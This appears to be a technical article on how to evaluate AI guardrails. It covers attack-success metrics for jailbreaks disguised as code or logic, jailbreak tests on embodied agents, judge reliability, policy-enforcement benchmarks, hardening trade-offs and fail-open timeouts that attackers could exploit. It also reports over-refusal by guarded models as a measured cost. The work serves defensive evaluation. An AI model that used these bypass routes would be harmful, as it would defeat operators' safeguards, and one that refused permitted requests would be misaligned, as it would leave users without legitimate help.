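The 99% share can't occur in a deployed system, because an attacker sends only the disguised text and the operator never has the plain request. A benchmark has the plain request because the test began with it. If the harness (the software that runs the test) passes it to the guardrail, the guardrail no longer has to detect the request through its disguise. Passing it along lowered attack success by a further 24 to 47 points.

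The same mistake can make other defences look more effective than they are. ECSO, for example, asks the model whether its own answer is harmful. If so, the model describes the attached image in words and then answers again without the image. Giving ECSO the plain request lowered attack success by 12 to 36 points compared with giving it the disguised text. In tests on hosted models, ECSO's largest apparent benefit fell from 63 points to 3 when it received what the attacker had sent.

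Zhang and colleagues predicted that the plain request would help ECSO mainly at the step where the model checks its answer for harm. When they supplied the plain request to one step at a time, supplying it to the checking step made no detectable difference. On attacks disguised as code, supplying it only to the final answering step lowered attack success by 18 points for one model and 26 for the other. But the model was then answering the plain request instead of the disguised one, so the test had replaced the attack with an easier one.

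A third defence, SemanticSmooth, rewrites the prompt in several ways and chooses among the resulting answers by majority vote. It generates those answers from the disguised text in both arrangements, and attack success against it changed by no more than three points.

The mistake is easy to make because ECSO's published code has a single field for the prompt, so it can't distinguish the text the attacker sent from the text the benchmark recorded. Zhang and colleagues also read the code of four other harnesses and a widely used image-jailbreak benchmark, which stores both texts without marking which is which. They found no published result inflated by this mistake, and the only demonstrated case is in their own experiments. Their findings are a good reason to check a harness, but weak evidence that existing scores are wrong.

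### Recovering the split

When a guardrail blocks a prompt in this kind of test, the harness returns a fixed refusal message and never calls the model. A reply therefore can't be both a block and a refusal by the model. The tester counts replies that exactly match the fixed message as blocks and uses a judge, usually another language model, to count refusals among the rest. Both steps work on stored replies, so testers can split old results without rerunning the test.

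The match has to be exact. A search for similar wording would count some of the model's own apologies as blocks.

People outside the system don't know the fixed message the guardrail returns when it blocks a request. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that used response codes, timing and wording to separate blocks from model refusals, with an F1 of 0.98. A response code alone may not be enough, since Anthropic uses the same stop code for both.

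Hosted models complicate this further because the provider may run its own filter. Zhang and colleagues count empty replies as refusals, which credits the model with that filter's blocks. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, attacks that disguised requests as code almost never succeeded, which the researchers attribute to a provider filter. A second guardrail therefore had almost nothing left to improve. They ran their main experiments on downloadable models to rule out provider filtering.

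Public rankings often mix guardrail blocks with the model's own refusals. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models (those anyone can download) locally without safety classifiers. A proprietary model's score can therefore include blocks by a filter, while an open-weight model's score reflects only its own refusals. This setup suits the index's purpose, which is to simulate what a motivated attacker could get from each model, but the gap between the two groups doesn't show whose training is better. The launch article discusses API refusals and model refusals separately, but the refusal rate in the score is the share of harmful requests refused, with no distinction between the two.

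*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* likewise counts refusal training, filters and monitors of the model's reasoning together as safeguards.

*RefusalBench* tested 19 models on identical biology research prompts in May 2026 and found strict refusal rates ranging from 0.1% to 94.6%. Of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code. *RefusalBench* attributes these refusals to the route by which users reach the model, not to the model's weights. That is plausible, but one code can cover several causes, so a shared code is weaker evidence than an exact match.

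### What the guardrail adds

The guardrail's share of refusals measures how often the guardrail, rather than the model, refused, but not how many successful attacks the guardrail prevented. An operator can measure that by running the same attacks on the same model without the guardrail, as Zhang and colleagues did for each cell. The table shows their results for WildGuard when it screened the attacker's input.

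| Attack and model | Blocks (of 100) | Guardrail's share | Attack success without guardrail | Attack success with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, InternVL3 | 100 | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Plain text, Pixtral | 100 | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| Disguised as code, InternVL3 | 28 | 45% | 57% | 48% |
| Disguised as logic, InternVL3 | 30 | 41% | 39% | 25% |
| Disguised as code, Pixtral | 28 | 44% | 60% | 44% |
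| Disguised as logic, Pixtral | 30 | 41% | 51% | 31% |

On plain text, WildGuard made every refusal for both models, but it prevented 45 successful attacks on one model and 5 on InternVL3, which would have stopped most of the attacks without it. The guardrail's share of refusals therefore does not measure how much harm it prevented.

The baseline also helps estimate how many blocks stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. WildGuard does not change the prompts it lets through, so it can lower attack success only through these blocks. They made up about 9 of its 28 blocks for InternVL3 on requests disguised as code, and about 20 of its 30 for Pixtral on requests disguised as logic. These estimates are rough, since the 9-point reduction in attack success against InternVL3 could be chance and was 16 points in the independent repeat.

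For a baseline to be useful, the guardrail must be the only difference between the two runs. A language model wrote the logic disguises and might have written them differently a second time, so Zhang and colleagues disguised each request once and used the same text in both runs, which let them compare the outcomes prompt by prompt.

The two runs should also happen close together. Zhang and colleagues found that repeating a test at a different time could shift attack success by up to ten points. Hosted models can shift even more. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tested models from ten developers on a set of biology prompts over a month. Most scores stayed flat, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November. If a tester had run the baseline in October and the guarded version a month later,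 the difference between the runs would have included that jump as well as the guardrail's effect.

### Getting past the guardrail and causing harm

The difference between a missed attack and actual harm is easier to see with agents that act in the world. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests guardrails for household robots in a simulator. It uses five jailbreak methods to modify 300 unsafe instructions, such as ones that would start a fire. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes. The hazard success rate is the share in which the harm occurs in the simulated home. The table gives averages over the five methods, with GPT-4o planning the robot's actions.

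| Guardrail | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% |
| RoboGuard | 82.1% | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading the instruction | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| MADRA | 22.1% | 13.4% |
| RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% |

More than half of the attacks did no harm even without a guardrail, because the robot refused or failed to carry them out. RoboGuard would rank last by bypass rate, yet it prevented about twice as much harm as AgentSpec. Wang, Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to reject a plan and have the robot make a new one.

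RoboGuard's two figures are inconsistent under the stated definitions. If it never intervened in 82% of episodes, it could have prevented harm in at most the other 18%, but harm fell by almost 24 points. The same mismatch appears for each of the five methods, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Perhaps episodes were counted as bypasses when RoboGuard rejected one plan and then accepted another. A benchmark for such guardrails should count revised plans separately from blocks and passes.

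An intervention doesn't always prevent harm either. Under one jailbreak method, RoboSafe's hazard success rate (4.35%) was slightly higher than its bypass rate (4.01%), so at least one episode probably ended in harm after RoboSafe intervened. RoboSafe checks each action just before the robot performs it, when earlier actions may already have done damage. Its low rates are also less impressive because it blocked 91% of safe instructions.

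### When the judge is wrong

Evaluators can sometimes tell whether an attack succeeded in a simulator by checking the final state of the objects. Wang, Wang and colleagues did this where the benchmark specified that state, and had GPT-4o judge the remaining episodes. Evaluators of a chatbot's answers usually have to rely on a judge alone.

Judges disagree partly because they use different criteria for a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues gave the same stored answers to four language-model judges, and the attack success rates differed by a factor of two to four. The judges differed mostly on answers that outlined an attack but left out the harmful details. In the comparisons tested, attack success fell under all four judges, so a reduction measured with one judge is more trustworthy than the success rate that judge reports.

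This is why scores from different judges aren't comparable, even when the benchmark has the same name. Stanford's HELM leaderboard, for example, sends HarmBench's requests without the attack methods and uses a different classifier than Mazeika and colleagues did.

A reply can be both a refusal and harmful if the model declines and then partly complies. Zhang and colleagues used separate judges for refusal and harm, and both labels applied to 259 of 5,000 replies. Subtracting refusals and successful attacks from the total would count those replies twice, and in four of the 20 further cells it gave a negative number of remaining replies. A scale with more than two levels can also capture such replies. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, the original XSTest evaluation used four levels, with labels from two human annotators and a GPT-4 judge.

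Judges' mistakes matter most when a guardrail works well. In an invented example, a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones, and a tester sends 1,000 attacks. Without a guardrail, 200 attacks draw harmful answers. The judge flags 180 of those and 32 harmless answers, so the measured attack success rate is 21.2%, close to the true rate of 20%. With a guardrail, 300 attacks reach the model and 10 draw harmful answers. The judge flags 9 of those and about 12 harmless answers, so the measured rate is 2.1%, about twice the true rate of 1%. More than half of the flagged answers are harmless, for the same reason that most of a guardrail's blocks are wrong when attacks are rare.

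Human reviewers can correct this quickly because they have only 21 flagged answers to read. They also need to read a random sample of the other 279 replies, which may contain harmful answers that the judge missed. If they read 100 of those and find nothing harmful, up to 3% of the 279, or about eight answers, could still be harmful.

Many benchmarks instead check the judge once, on a sample of answers that people have labelled. Plain agreement has the same weakness as accuracy: if 95% of answers are refusals, a judge that labels everything a refusal scores 95%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

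kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A judge that always answers "refusal" has a kappa of 0, and a perfect judge has a kappa of 1. In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured a kappa of 0.86 for their judge. A kappa from one benchmark may not hold on another, particularly behind a guardrail, where the few answers left to judge may be unusually ambiguous.

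Repeat judging measures random error in the judge's labels. One hosted model gave the same 100 answers in two runs, so any change in the labels came from the judge. Zhang and colleagues found that seven labels changed for one type of attack and three for another, but the changes mostly cancelled out, and attack success moved by only one point for each type. Repeat judging can't reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time, so people have to check the labels for those.

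Sometimes a judge returns no label because a content filter blocks the harmful text the judge was supposed to read. DataRobot's *safety_refusal* test marks these cases as inconclusive. Counting them as successes or failures would add the filter's errors to the guardrail's score.

### The counts to publish

Separating the guardrail's blocks from the model's own refusals mostly requires a few counts. The table gives these counts for WildGuard and InternVL3 on requests disguised as code, where the guardrail received the text as sent.

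| Count | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacks sent | 100 |
| Blocked by the guardrail | 28 |
| Refused by the model | 21 |
| Refused and then partly answered | 13 |
| Answered harmfully without refusing | 35 |
| Neither refused nor harmful | 3 |
| Inconclusive | 0 |
| Harmful answers without the guardrail | 57 |

Attack success is the 13 partial answers plus the 35 full ones, or 48%. For the matched run, a tester should also report how many attacks succeeded only without the guardrail and how many succeeded only with it, because those two counts determine whether the difference could be chance. Next to the table, the tester should state exactly what text or images the guardrail received, which judge labelled the answers, how many of its labels people checked, and how many they overturned.

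Refusals of harmless requests also need to be traced to either the guardrail or the model. In the main grid of tests by Zhang and colleagues, the configuration with the lowest attack success on Gemini models refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests. The operator can raise the guardrail's threshold or replace it if it causes such refusals, but changing the guardrail won't help if the model refuses by itself.

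## Testing whether written policies are still enforced

A test that shows the guardrail refused a request, rather than the model, doesn't show whether the operator's policy called for a refusal. An airline's policy might forbid its assistant from promising refunds but let it discuss a booking with a travel agent named on it and answer questions about past accidents. Guardrails such as Llama Guard are instead trained to detect the same list of harms in every product, such as violence and self-harm. A written policy can forbid things that are harmless elsewhere, such as offering a discount, and allow things that a general filter might flag, such as anatomical terms on a medical site.

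Mistakes about such rules can be expensive. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani et al., 2025) cites the case of Air Canada, which a tribunal held liable for refunds its chatbot had mistakenly offered.

### Why an attack score says little about written rules

Hoover and colleagues tested guardrails on six safety benchmarks and on DynaBench, their own benchmark for enforcing written policies. DynaBench's test set has 543 conversations, each with a policy of 1 to 91 rules, and the guardrail must decide whether the assistant broke any of them. Typical rules are to authorise returns only for orders from the last 60 days, or to pass customers with large budgets to the sales team.

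| Guardrail | Average F1, six safety benchmarks | F1, DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 80.0% | 20.9% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.5% | 22.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a guardrail | 76.9% | 70.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1% | 73.1% |

GPT-4o-mini has a lower safety average than WildGuard but more than three times its score on written policies, so DynaBench is not simply a harder test. The specialised safety guardrails weren't built to enforce written policies. To test Llama Guard, for example, the researchers had to add a custom harm category called "Policy Violations". The results therefore don't count against those guardrails as safety filters, but they do show that a safety score is a poor guide to policy enforcement.

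A training experiment supports this more directly, because every version started from the same small model, Qwen3-4B. Training on safety data alone raised the model's F1 from 41.0% to 79.6% on WildGuard's test set, which includes adversarial prompts, but only from 26.7% to 33.3% on DynaBench. Training on written policies alone raised the DynaBench score to 75.4%.

The same gap appears when guardrails monitor agents. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyGuardBench, a set of 59,997 pairs, each with one rule and a record of a web agent's actions. Some violations build up over several steps, as when an agent adds items to a basket until the total exceeds a budget. Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 seem to have made little use of the rules. Llama Guard 3 and 4 were right about 42% of the time, which is what a guardrail would score by calling every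 pair a violation, since 42.4% of them are. Their F1 scores fit the same explanation. Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.2%, so it must have flagged almost nothing.

PolicyGuard-4B, which Wen and colleagues trained on other pairs from the benchmark, was right 90.1% of the time. Accuracy much higher than that is hard to measure with this test, because people who relabelled 287 of the pairs agreed with only 89.8% of the original labels.

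Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *GUARDSET-X* from real policies. The dataset was first called PolyGuard, which is also the name of an unrelated multilingual guardrail. An automated agent collected more than 150 published policies in eight domains, including law, finance and social media, and a language model extracted more than 1,000 rules from them. For each rule, other models wrote content that breaks it and content on the same topic that complies. Some examples also contain added text meant to fool the guardrail. Scores varied widely by domain. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 83.5% on cybersecurity, 39.0% on code generation and 5.3% on rules from the EU's AI Act, so an operator in one field can't rely on a score from another.

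Rules about an agent's tools need a different kind of test, because an agent can break a policy with a tool it is allowed to use. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, built PolicyGym, a dataset in which every violation uses a permitted tool. For example, a policy may allow bank transfers of up to $500, and the agent proposes a larger one. The guardrail receives the request, the proposed call, the policy and the visible state of the system, and must decide before the call runs.

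### Naming every broken rule

DynaBench and PolicyGuardBench require a yes-or-no answer from the guardrail, whereas *SafePyramid*, which appeared in June 2026, requires it to list every rule that a conversation breaks. *SafePyramid* also argues that many DynaBench rules, such as "Never use emojis", are closer to general instructions than to safety policies.

The benchmark has 1,000 conversations, averaging 12.8 turns, in ten areas such as fraud, privacy and defamation. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies and 61,699 distinct rules. Language models wrote the conversations and policies. For each policy, three models that had not written it chose the labels by majority vote, and experts reviewed a sample.

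At level L0, each rule can be judged separately. Some rules are distractors, which concern the topic of the conversation but don't apply to anything the assistant did. L1 adds rules that change the effect of others. An exception might waive a rule when the user faces a deadline, but require the assistant to tell the user to wait for legal clearance. A conditional rule can turn acceptable behaviour into a violation. L2 keeps this structure but rewrites the policy in the invented terms of a fictional framework, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training about ordinary policies.

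| | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rules per policy | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| Average broken rules per conversation | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Exact match, GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Exact match, Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Exact match, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| The same guardrail, judging one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on the benchmark's main score, which averages the exact-match rate with three looser versions. When a conversation breaks six rules, the loosest version accepts an answer that omits one of them and wrongly includes another rule. Claude Opus 4.7 has a higher exact-match rate than GPT-5.5 at L0 and L2.

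An exact match is much stricter than a correct decision to block or allow. If a conversation breaks five rules and the guardrail finds four, it will rightly block, but the answer doesn't count as a match. Long policies also make exact matches harder. Suppose a model judges each rule correctly 96.2% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It would get a whole policy right 54% of the time with 16.1 rules and 33% of the time with 28.7. Length alone could therefore account for GPT-5.5's fall from L0 to L1. With 33 rules, the same calculation gives 28%, more than twice GPT-5.5's result at L2, so the unfamiliar framework must also make the task harder.

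The calculation treats all rules as equally hard, but they aren't. At L1, most models made most of their mistakes on exceptions, often because they reacted to one phrase and missed context that ruled out the exception. At L0, a common mistake was matching a keyword without checking who had said it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the assistant had only quoted or denied as the assistant's own view.

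*SafePyramid* does not measure how often a guardrail would wrongly block a conversation. At L0, conversations break 5.5 rules on average and never more than eight, so at least two thirds of them must break some rule. A guardrail that blocked everything would make the right decision on all of those, but it would get no credit for exactly matching the list of broken rules. Operators need that list if they have to tell users which rule they broke, or if they respond differently to different violations. The list also matters when a rule changes, because a guardrail that blocks for the wrong reason may keep blocking after the operator removes the rule that was actually broken.

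The results for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b suggest that giving a model one rule at a time, along with the related rules, is a practical remedy. At L1, the model almost never got a whole policy right, but it scored 42.3% when it judged rules this way. Most of its trouble at that level came from handling the policy as a whole. The same change raised GPT-5.5's main score only from 54.2% to 55.5%.

The scores leave out cases the model refused to answer, and GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of cases. If the refusals were spread evenly and counted as failures, its 54.0% at L0 would fall to about 50%. There is no human baseline, so nobody knows how often a trained reviewer would produce the exact list. The results date from June 2026 and don't cover the strongest models now available.

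### Changing the policy and keeping the content

A guardrail can reach the right verdict without using the policy. Suppose an airline's assistant gives a passenger's flight details to an unnamed caller and the guardrail flags it. The guardrail may have applied the airline's rule on third parties, or it may flag any disclosure of personal details. A tester can find out which by editing the policy. Deleting the rule should change the verdict to "safe", provided no other rule applies, but moving it elsewhere in the list should leave the verdict unchanged.

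*LPG* reports such a removal test on three models. The researchers took conversations that broke a policy and deleted only the broken rules, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, a version of it that writes out its reasoning did so in 82%, and DynaGuard-8B, the only specialised guardrail of the three, did so in 36%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state what they are percentages of. Most likely, each covers only the violations that the model had flagged before the deletion. Qwen3-4B's 64% would then describe only the minority of violations that it caught, and the three models' figures would describe different sets of conversations. Two other readings conflict with the paper's accuracy and F1 scores, which imply that Qwen3-4B flagged at most 30% of violations to begin with. Its 64% therefore can't be the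 share of all violations that it first flagged and then passed. If the figures counted every "safe" verdict after the deletion, including cases that the model had never flagged, Qwen3-4B should have scored about 70% or more just by repeating its misses.

Some verdicts may also have changed for no good reason. In a separate test on GuardSet-X, Qwen3-4B's verdicts were consistent only 79.6% of the time when the researchers shuffled the rules. A removal test therefore needs a control in which the tester deletes a rule that doesn't apply and counts how many verdicts change.

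The comparison in *LPG* doesn't show that fine-tuning on policies "eroded" the reasoning ability that general models retain, as the paper concludes. DynaGuard-8B was fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B, but the general model in the test was the smaller Qwen3-4B. The difference could come from the base model, the training or the different cases that each model flagged. Hoover and colleagues did compare DynaGuard-8B with its own base, and F1 on DynaBench rose from 60.7% for Qwen3-8B to 73.1% for DynaGuard-8B. Fine-tuning could still have made the model less sensitive to individual rules while improving its score. Running the removal test on Qwen3-8B before and after fine-tuning would settle the question.

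The shuffling test gives better evidence of a weakness in DynaGuard-8B because it compares the guardrail with itself. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% with the rules in their original order to 74.2% with them shuffled. This weakness does not always lower accuracy. GuardReasoner-3B's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 67.1% after shuffling, although its verdicts were consistent only 65.7% of the time. Testers should therefore count changed verdicts as well as compare accuracy.

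Editing policies can also distort an average by changing how many cases a guardrail should pass. *LPG* modifies DynaBench by shuffling half of the policies and deleting the violated rules from 30% of the violating cases. DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.5%, which suggests that it had relied partly on the original form of the test. But Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.1%. It passes nearly everything, and the modified test contains more cases that should pass.

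Scoring matched pairs avoids this. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does so with images. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 tests built from 265 images, nearly all of which are acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. A nude image, for example, might be allowed in medical education and blocked on a family site. The main score uses pairs of tests with the same image and type of risk but opposite correct verdicts, and a guardrail gets credit only if it judges both correctly.

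| Guardrail | F1 | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 51.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

Random guessing would get both verdicts right in 25% of pairs. GuardReasoner-VL-3B scores far lower because it gives nearly every image the same verdict under both policies. Its F1 is slightly higher than GPT-5.4's, so an operator who looked only at F1 would not notice that changing the policy barely affects the model's verdicts. Text guardrails may behave differently, but the same scoring would work for them.

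### Comparing a guardrail before and after hardening

Hardening a guardrail means retraining or adjusting it to stop more attacks. To check whether the guardrail still enforces its written policies afterward, a tester needs a set of allowed and forbidden cases that were not used in the hardening. The tester runs the original and hardened versions on these cases with the same policy text, each version at the threshold it uses in the product.

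Suppose the airline does this with 1,000 cases (the numbers are invented). The hardened version gets 40 cases wrong that the old one got right, and 30 cases right that the old one got wrong. On the other 930, the two versions are both right or both wrong. With n cases, of which b are newly wrong and c newly right, the change in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

change = (c − b)/n

standard error = √[b + c − (c − b)²/n] / n.

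Accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.84 points. The 95% confidence interval for the change (±1.96 standard errors) is about −2.6 to +0.6 points. It includes zero, so the loss is not statistically significant.

That doesn't show that enforcement held up, because the interval also includes losses of more than 2 points. With only 100 cases and the same proportions, the interval would run from −6.2 to +4.2, making a significant loss even harder to detect. The airline should decide before the test how large a loss it can accept, and conclude that enforcement has held up only if the interval excludes any larger loss. If that limit is 2 points, the hardened guardrail hasn't passed.

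The margin also determines how many cases the airline needs. If 7% of cases continued to change and the loss stayed at 1.0 point, about 2,700 cases would rule out a loss of 2 points. If the hardening had in fact made no difference to accuracy, about 1,400 cases would give an 80% chance of ruling out a loss that large. The airline would need more cases if many of them shared a policy, since those tend to fail together.

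A single figure for all cases can also hide two opposite changes. Suppose half of the airline's cases are forbidden and half are allowed.

| Cases | Number | Newly wrong | Newly right | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden by the policy | 500 | 5 | 25 | +4.0 | +1.9 to +6.1 |
| Allowed by the policy | 500 | 35 | 5 | −6.0 | −8.4 to −3.6 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 30 | −1.0 | −2.6 to +0.6 |

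The hardened guardrail now misses fewer violations but wrongly blocks more permitted requests. Both changes are significant, yet they nearly cancel out in the total number of errors. The airline therefore needs separate margins for missed violations and wrongful blocks.

Two easy checks make the result more reliable. Running the old version twice shows how many verdicts change without any hardening. Only 70 cases changed, so people can also read them all and correct the labels, which is worth doing when label errors are as common as they seem to be in PolicyGuardBench.

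### A guardrail retrained on attacks

Shang and colleagues used PolicyGym to compare a guardrail before and after retraining. One language model wrote requests designed to make an agent break its policy, and a second model, acting as the agent, proposed tool calls in response. The researchers retrained the guardrail, which was based on Qwen3-14B, over ten rounds of new attacks. Half of each round's training data consisted of compliant calls, including some that the guardrail had wrongly blocked. The original and final versions then judged the same recorded sessions. An attack succeeded if at least one forbidden call ran before the guardrail blocked a call.

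| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, familiar types of scenario | 105 of 535 (19.6%) | 44 of 535 (8.2%) |
| Harmless sessions blocked, familiar types | 19 of 535 (3.6%) | 40 of 535 (7.5%) |
| Successful attacks, new types of scenario | 26 of 152 (17.1%) | 12 of 152 (7.9%) |
| Harmless sessions blocked, new types | 3 of 152 (2.0%) | 9 of 152 (5.9%) |

On the familiar types, the retrained guardrail blocks about twice as many harmless sessions as before. An overall accuracy score would not show this increase, because total errors fell from 124 to 84. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts on harmless sessions changed in each direction. Even if as many changed as the totals allow, the 95% interval for the increase in wrongful blocks would run from 1.1 to 6.7 percentage points, treating sessions as independent. An operator who tolerates an increase of at most 2 points could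 not accept this version on that evidence.

The finished guardrail still compares well with using no guardrail. With the policy in its prompt and no guardrail, the agent ran forbidden calls in 14.8% of the attack sessions and rejected 8.8% of the harmless requests.

Part of the gain came from a change in how readily the guardrail blocks calls. It can also flag a call for verification without stopping it, and the original version often did this when it should have blocked. When Shang and colleagues rescored both versions, counting every such flag as a block, the retraining barely changed attack success on the familiar types (3.2% before, 3.0% after), while wrongful blocks fell from 14.6% to 12.5%.

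An operator could have had roughly half of the improvement without retraining. If the original guardrail used the stricter rule in a random 36% of sessions, it would block 7.5% of harmless sessions, the same as the retrained version. Attack success would fall from 19.6% to about 13.8%, compared with 8.2% after retraining.

Equal totals don't mean equal behaviour either. The researchers also trained a version in which the attacker's list of strategies never changed. On the new types of scenario, this version and the main one each blocked nine harmless sessions, but only seven were the same. An operator who switched between them would see no change in the rate of harmless sessions blocked, but some users would be newly blocked.

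The effect of hardening on enforcement also depended on the policies in the test. On PolicyGuardBench, the retrained guardrail still missed 9.9% of violations, and wrongful blocks fell from 9.0% to 8.6%. On 180 cases with simulated tool responses, missed violations fell from 20.0% to 2.2%, but wrongful blocks rose by about 13 percentage points. An operator should therefore run the comparison on its own policy.

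Hardening a guardrail with general safety data may affect policy enforcement differently from hardening it with violations of the operator's policy. In the training experiment by Hoover and colleagues, replacing half of 40,000 policy examples with safety examples raised F1 on WildGuard's test set from 68.0% to 77.2% but lowered F1 on DynaBench from 75.4% to 66.7%. With 40,000 examples of each kind, the DynaBench score was 71.8%. Much of the loss therefore seems to have come from having fewer policy examples, and the remaining 3.6 points could be due to chance in a test of 543 conversations. A developer who adds attacks to a guardrail's training data should keep all of the policy examples.

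## Delay, cost and interrupted tasks

A guardrail can apply every rule in the policy correctly and still be too slow, too expensive or too disruptive to use. If the airline's assistant takes eight extra seconds to answer, some customers will give up and leave without help, as they might if the guardrail had blocked them. Detection rates don't measure these problems, and there is no agreed test that does. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an article produced in partnership with NVIDIA, notes that guardrail models have no common evaluation standard.

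In 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed the Security-Efficiency-Utility framework, an early attempt to cover more than detection. It groups the measures described earlier into security (attack success and missed attacks), efficiency (added delay and GPU memory), and utility (false positives).

The framework doesn't measure whether an agent finishes its task. It also compares average response times, which can hide rare long waits, and GPU memory, which matters little to an operator who pays for a guardrail by the request. The measures in this table fill those gaps.

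| Quantity | What to report |
|---|---|
| Added delay | Median and slowest 1%, on harmless requests |
| Cost | Price per 1,000 requests at the expected traffic |
| Failures | Share of requests with no verdict in time, and what the system then does |
| Task completion | Share of harmless tasks finished, with and without the guardrail |
| Recovery | Share of interrupted tasks that the user or agent still finishes |

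### Delay and cost

Benchmarks should measure delay on harmless requests because blocked ones can be misleading. When an input filter blocks an attack, the model never runs, so the response is often faster than it would be without a guardrail. A slow filter could therefore seem to save time on a test full of attacks.

The average delay is not enough either, because it can hide a small share of slow requests. Suppose a guardrail takes 50 milliseconds for 98% of requests and three seconds for the other 2%. The average is 109 milliseconds, which is not close to either delay. In BELLS-O, PIGuard's delay averaged 0.21 seconds, but it was about 0.03 seconds on five of the six attack datasets and 1.1 seconds on the sixth, which has long prompts. An operator whose users paste in whole documents should expect the longer delay.

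Each additional check also makes a long wait more likely. If 1% of checks are slow, a task with ten checks has about a 10% chance of including at least one slow check.

The total delay a guardrail adds to an agent's task is the delay per check multiplied by the number of checks. *StepGuard* (2026) reports 599.9 milliseconds per check and 4.22 checks per task on AgentDojo, or 2.53 seconds per task. That was 7.24% of the total time, so the average task took about 35 seconds. The same delay would be far more noticeable before a one-line answer in a chat. *DreamGuard* (2026) reports an average of 0.025 seconds per check and found that a guardrail that reasons with a language model was about 250 times slower. At 4.22 checks per task, the slower guardrail would add roughly 26 seconds.

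A guardrail's cost depends heavily on how the operator runs it. Waibl and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a specialised filter, on a rented GPU. It cost $0.129 per 1,000 requests when it handled one request at a time, about twice as much as the general model gpt-oss-120b through a commercial service ($0.064). When they processed 512 requests together on a cheaper GPU, the filter's cost fell to $0.004 per 1,000.

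Batching lowers the cost per prompt but doesn't shorten the wait. The filter averaged 10.3 milliseconds per prompt in batches, but each request has to wait for its whole batch, and a full batch took about five seconds. A service with little traffic may not fill a batch at all. The first GPU cost $2.39 an hour, so an operator who reserved it all day to handle 1,000 requests would pay about $57.

### When the guardrail gives no verdict

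A guardrail can crash, time out or return something the system can't interpret. The system then either blocks the request (failing closed) or passes it unchecked (failing open). Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a vendor's guide, advises operators to choose between these before an outage. It recommends failing closed for safety-critical checks, such as removing personal data, and failing open for minor ones, such as adjusting tone.

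Whether a guardrail fails open or closed when it times out can matter more than its accuracy. For example, suppose a guardrail wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and times out on 0.5% of all requests. If it fails closed, it blocks about 0.6% of harmless requests, six times its false-positive rate. If it fails open, an attacker can bypass it by causing a timeout, perhaps with a very long input.

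Benchmarks often leave these cases out. BELLS-O excludes replies without a verdict, such as error messages, truncated answers and written refusals to classify the prompt. This matters most for gpt-oss-20b, a small general model. It gave no verdict on 1,294 of the 5,507 attacks in the in-house jailbreak set and 64 of the 899 harmless prompts. Its published rates can be recalculated under each policy.

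| gpt-oss-20b, in-house jailbreak set | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing verdicts excluded | 70.0% | 6.1% |
| Missing verdicts passed (fail open) | 53.6% | 5.7% |
| Missing verdicts blocked (fail closed) | 77.0% | 12.8% |

All three rows are correct, but only the last two describe deployable systems. Failing closed looks fairly good here because the model left attacks unanswered more often than harmless prompts, whereas an ordinary outage would affect both equally.

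For an agent, the timing of the failure also matters, because failing closed partway through a rebooking can leave the airline's customer without a seat. A test should therefore cut off the guardrail partway through tasks as well as at the start.

### What BELLS-O found

BELLS-O reports detection, false positives, delay and cost for 33 systems from 17 developers. The best specialised filters and general models were about equally accurate at content moderation, which means spotting plainly harmful requests or answers. The table compares the three leading systems on requests with two other specialised filters. The detection rates of the leading three did not differ significantly.

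| Guardrail | Type | Detection | False positives | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s |
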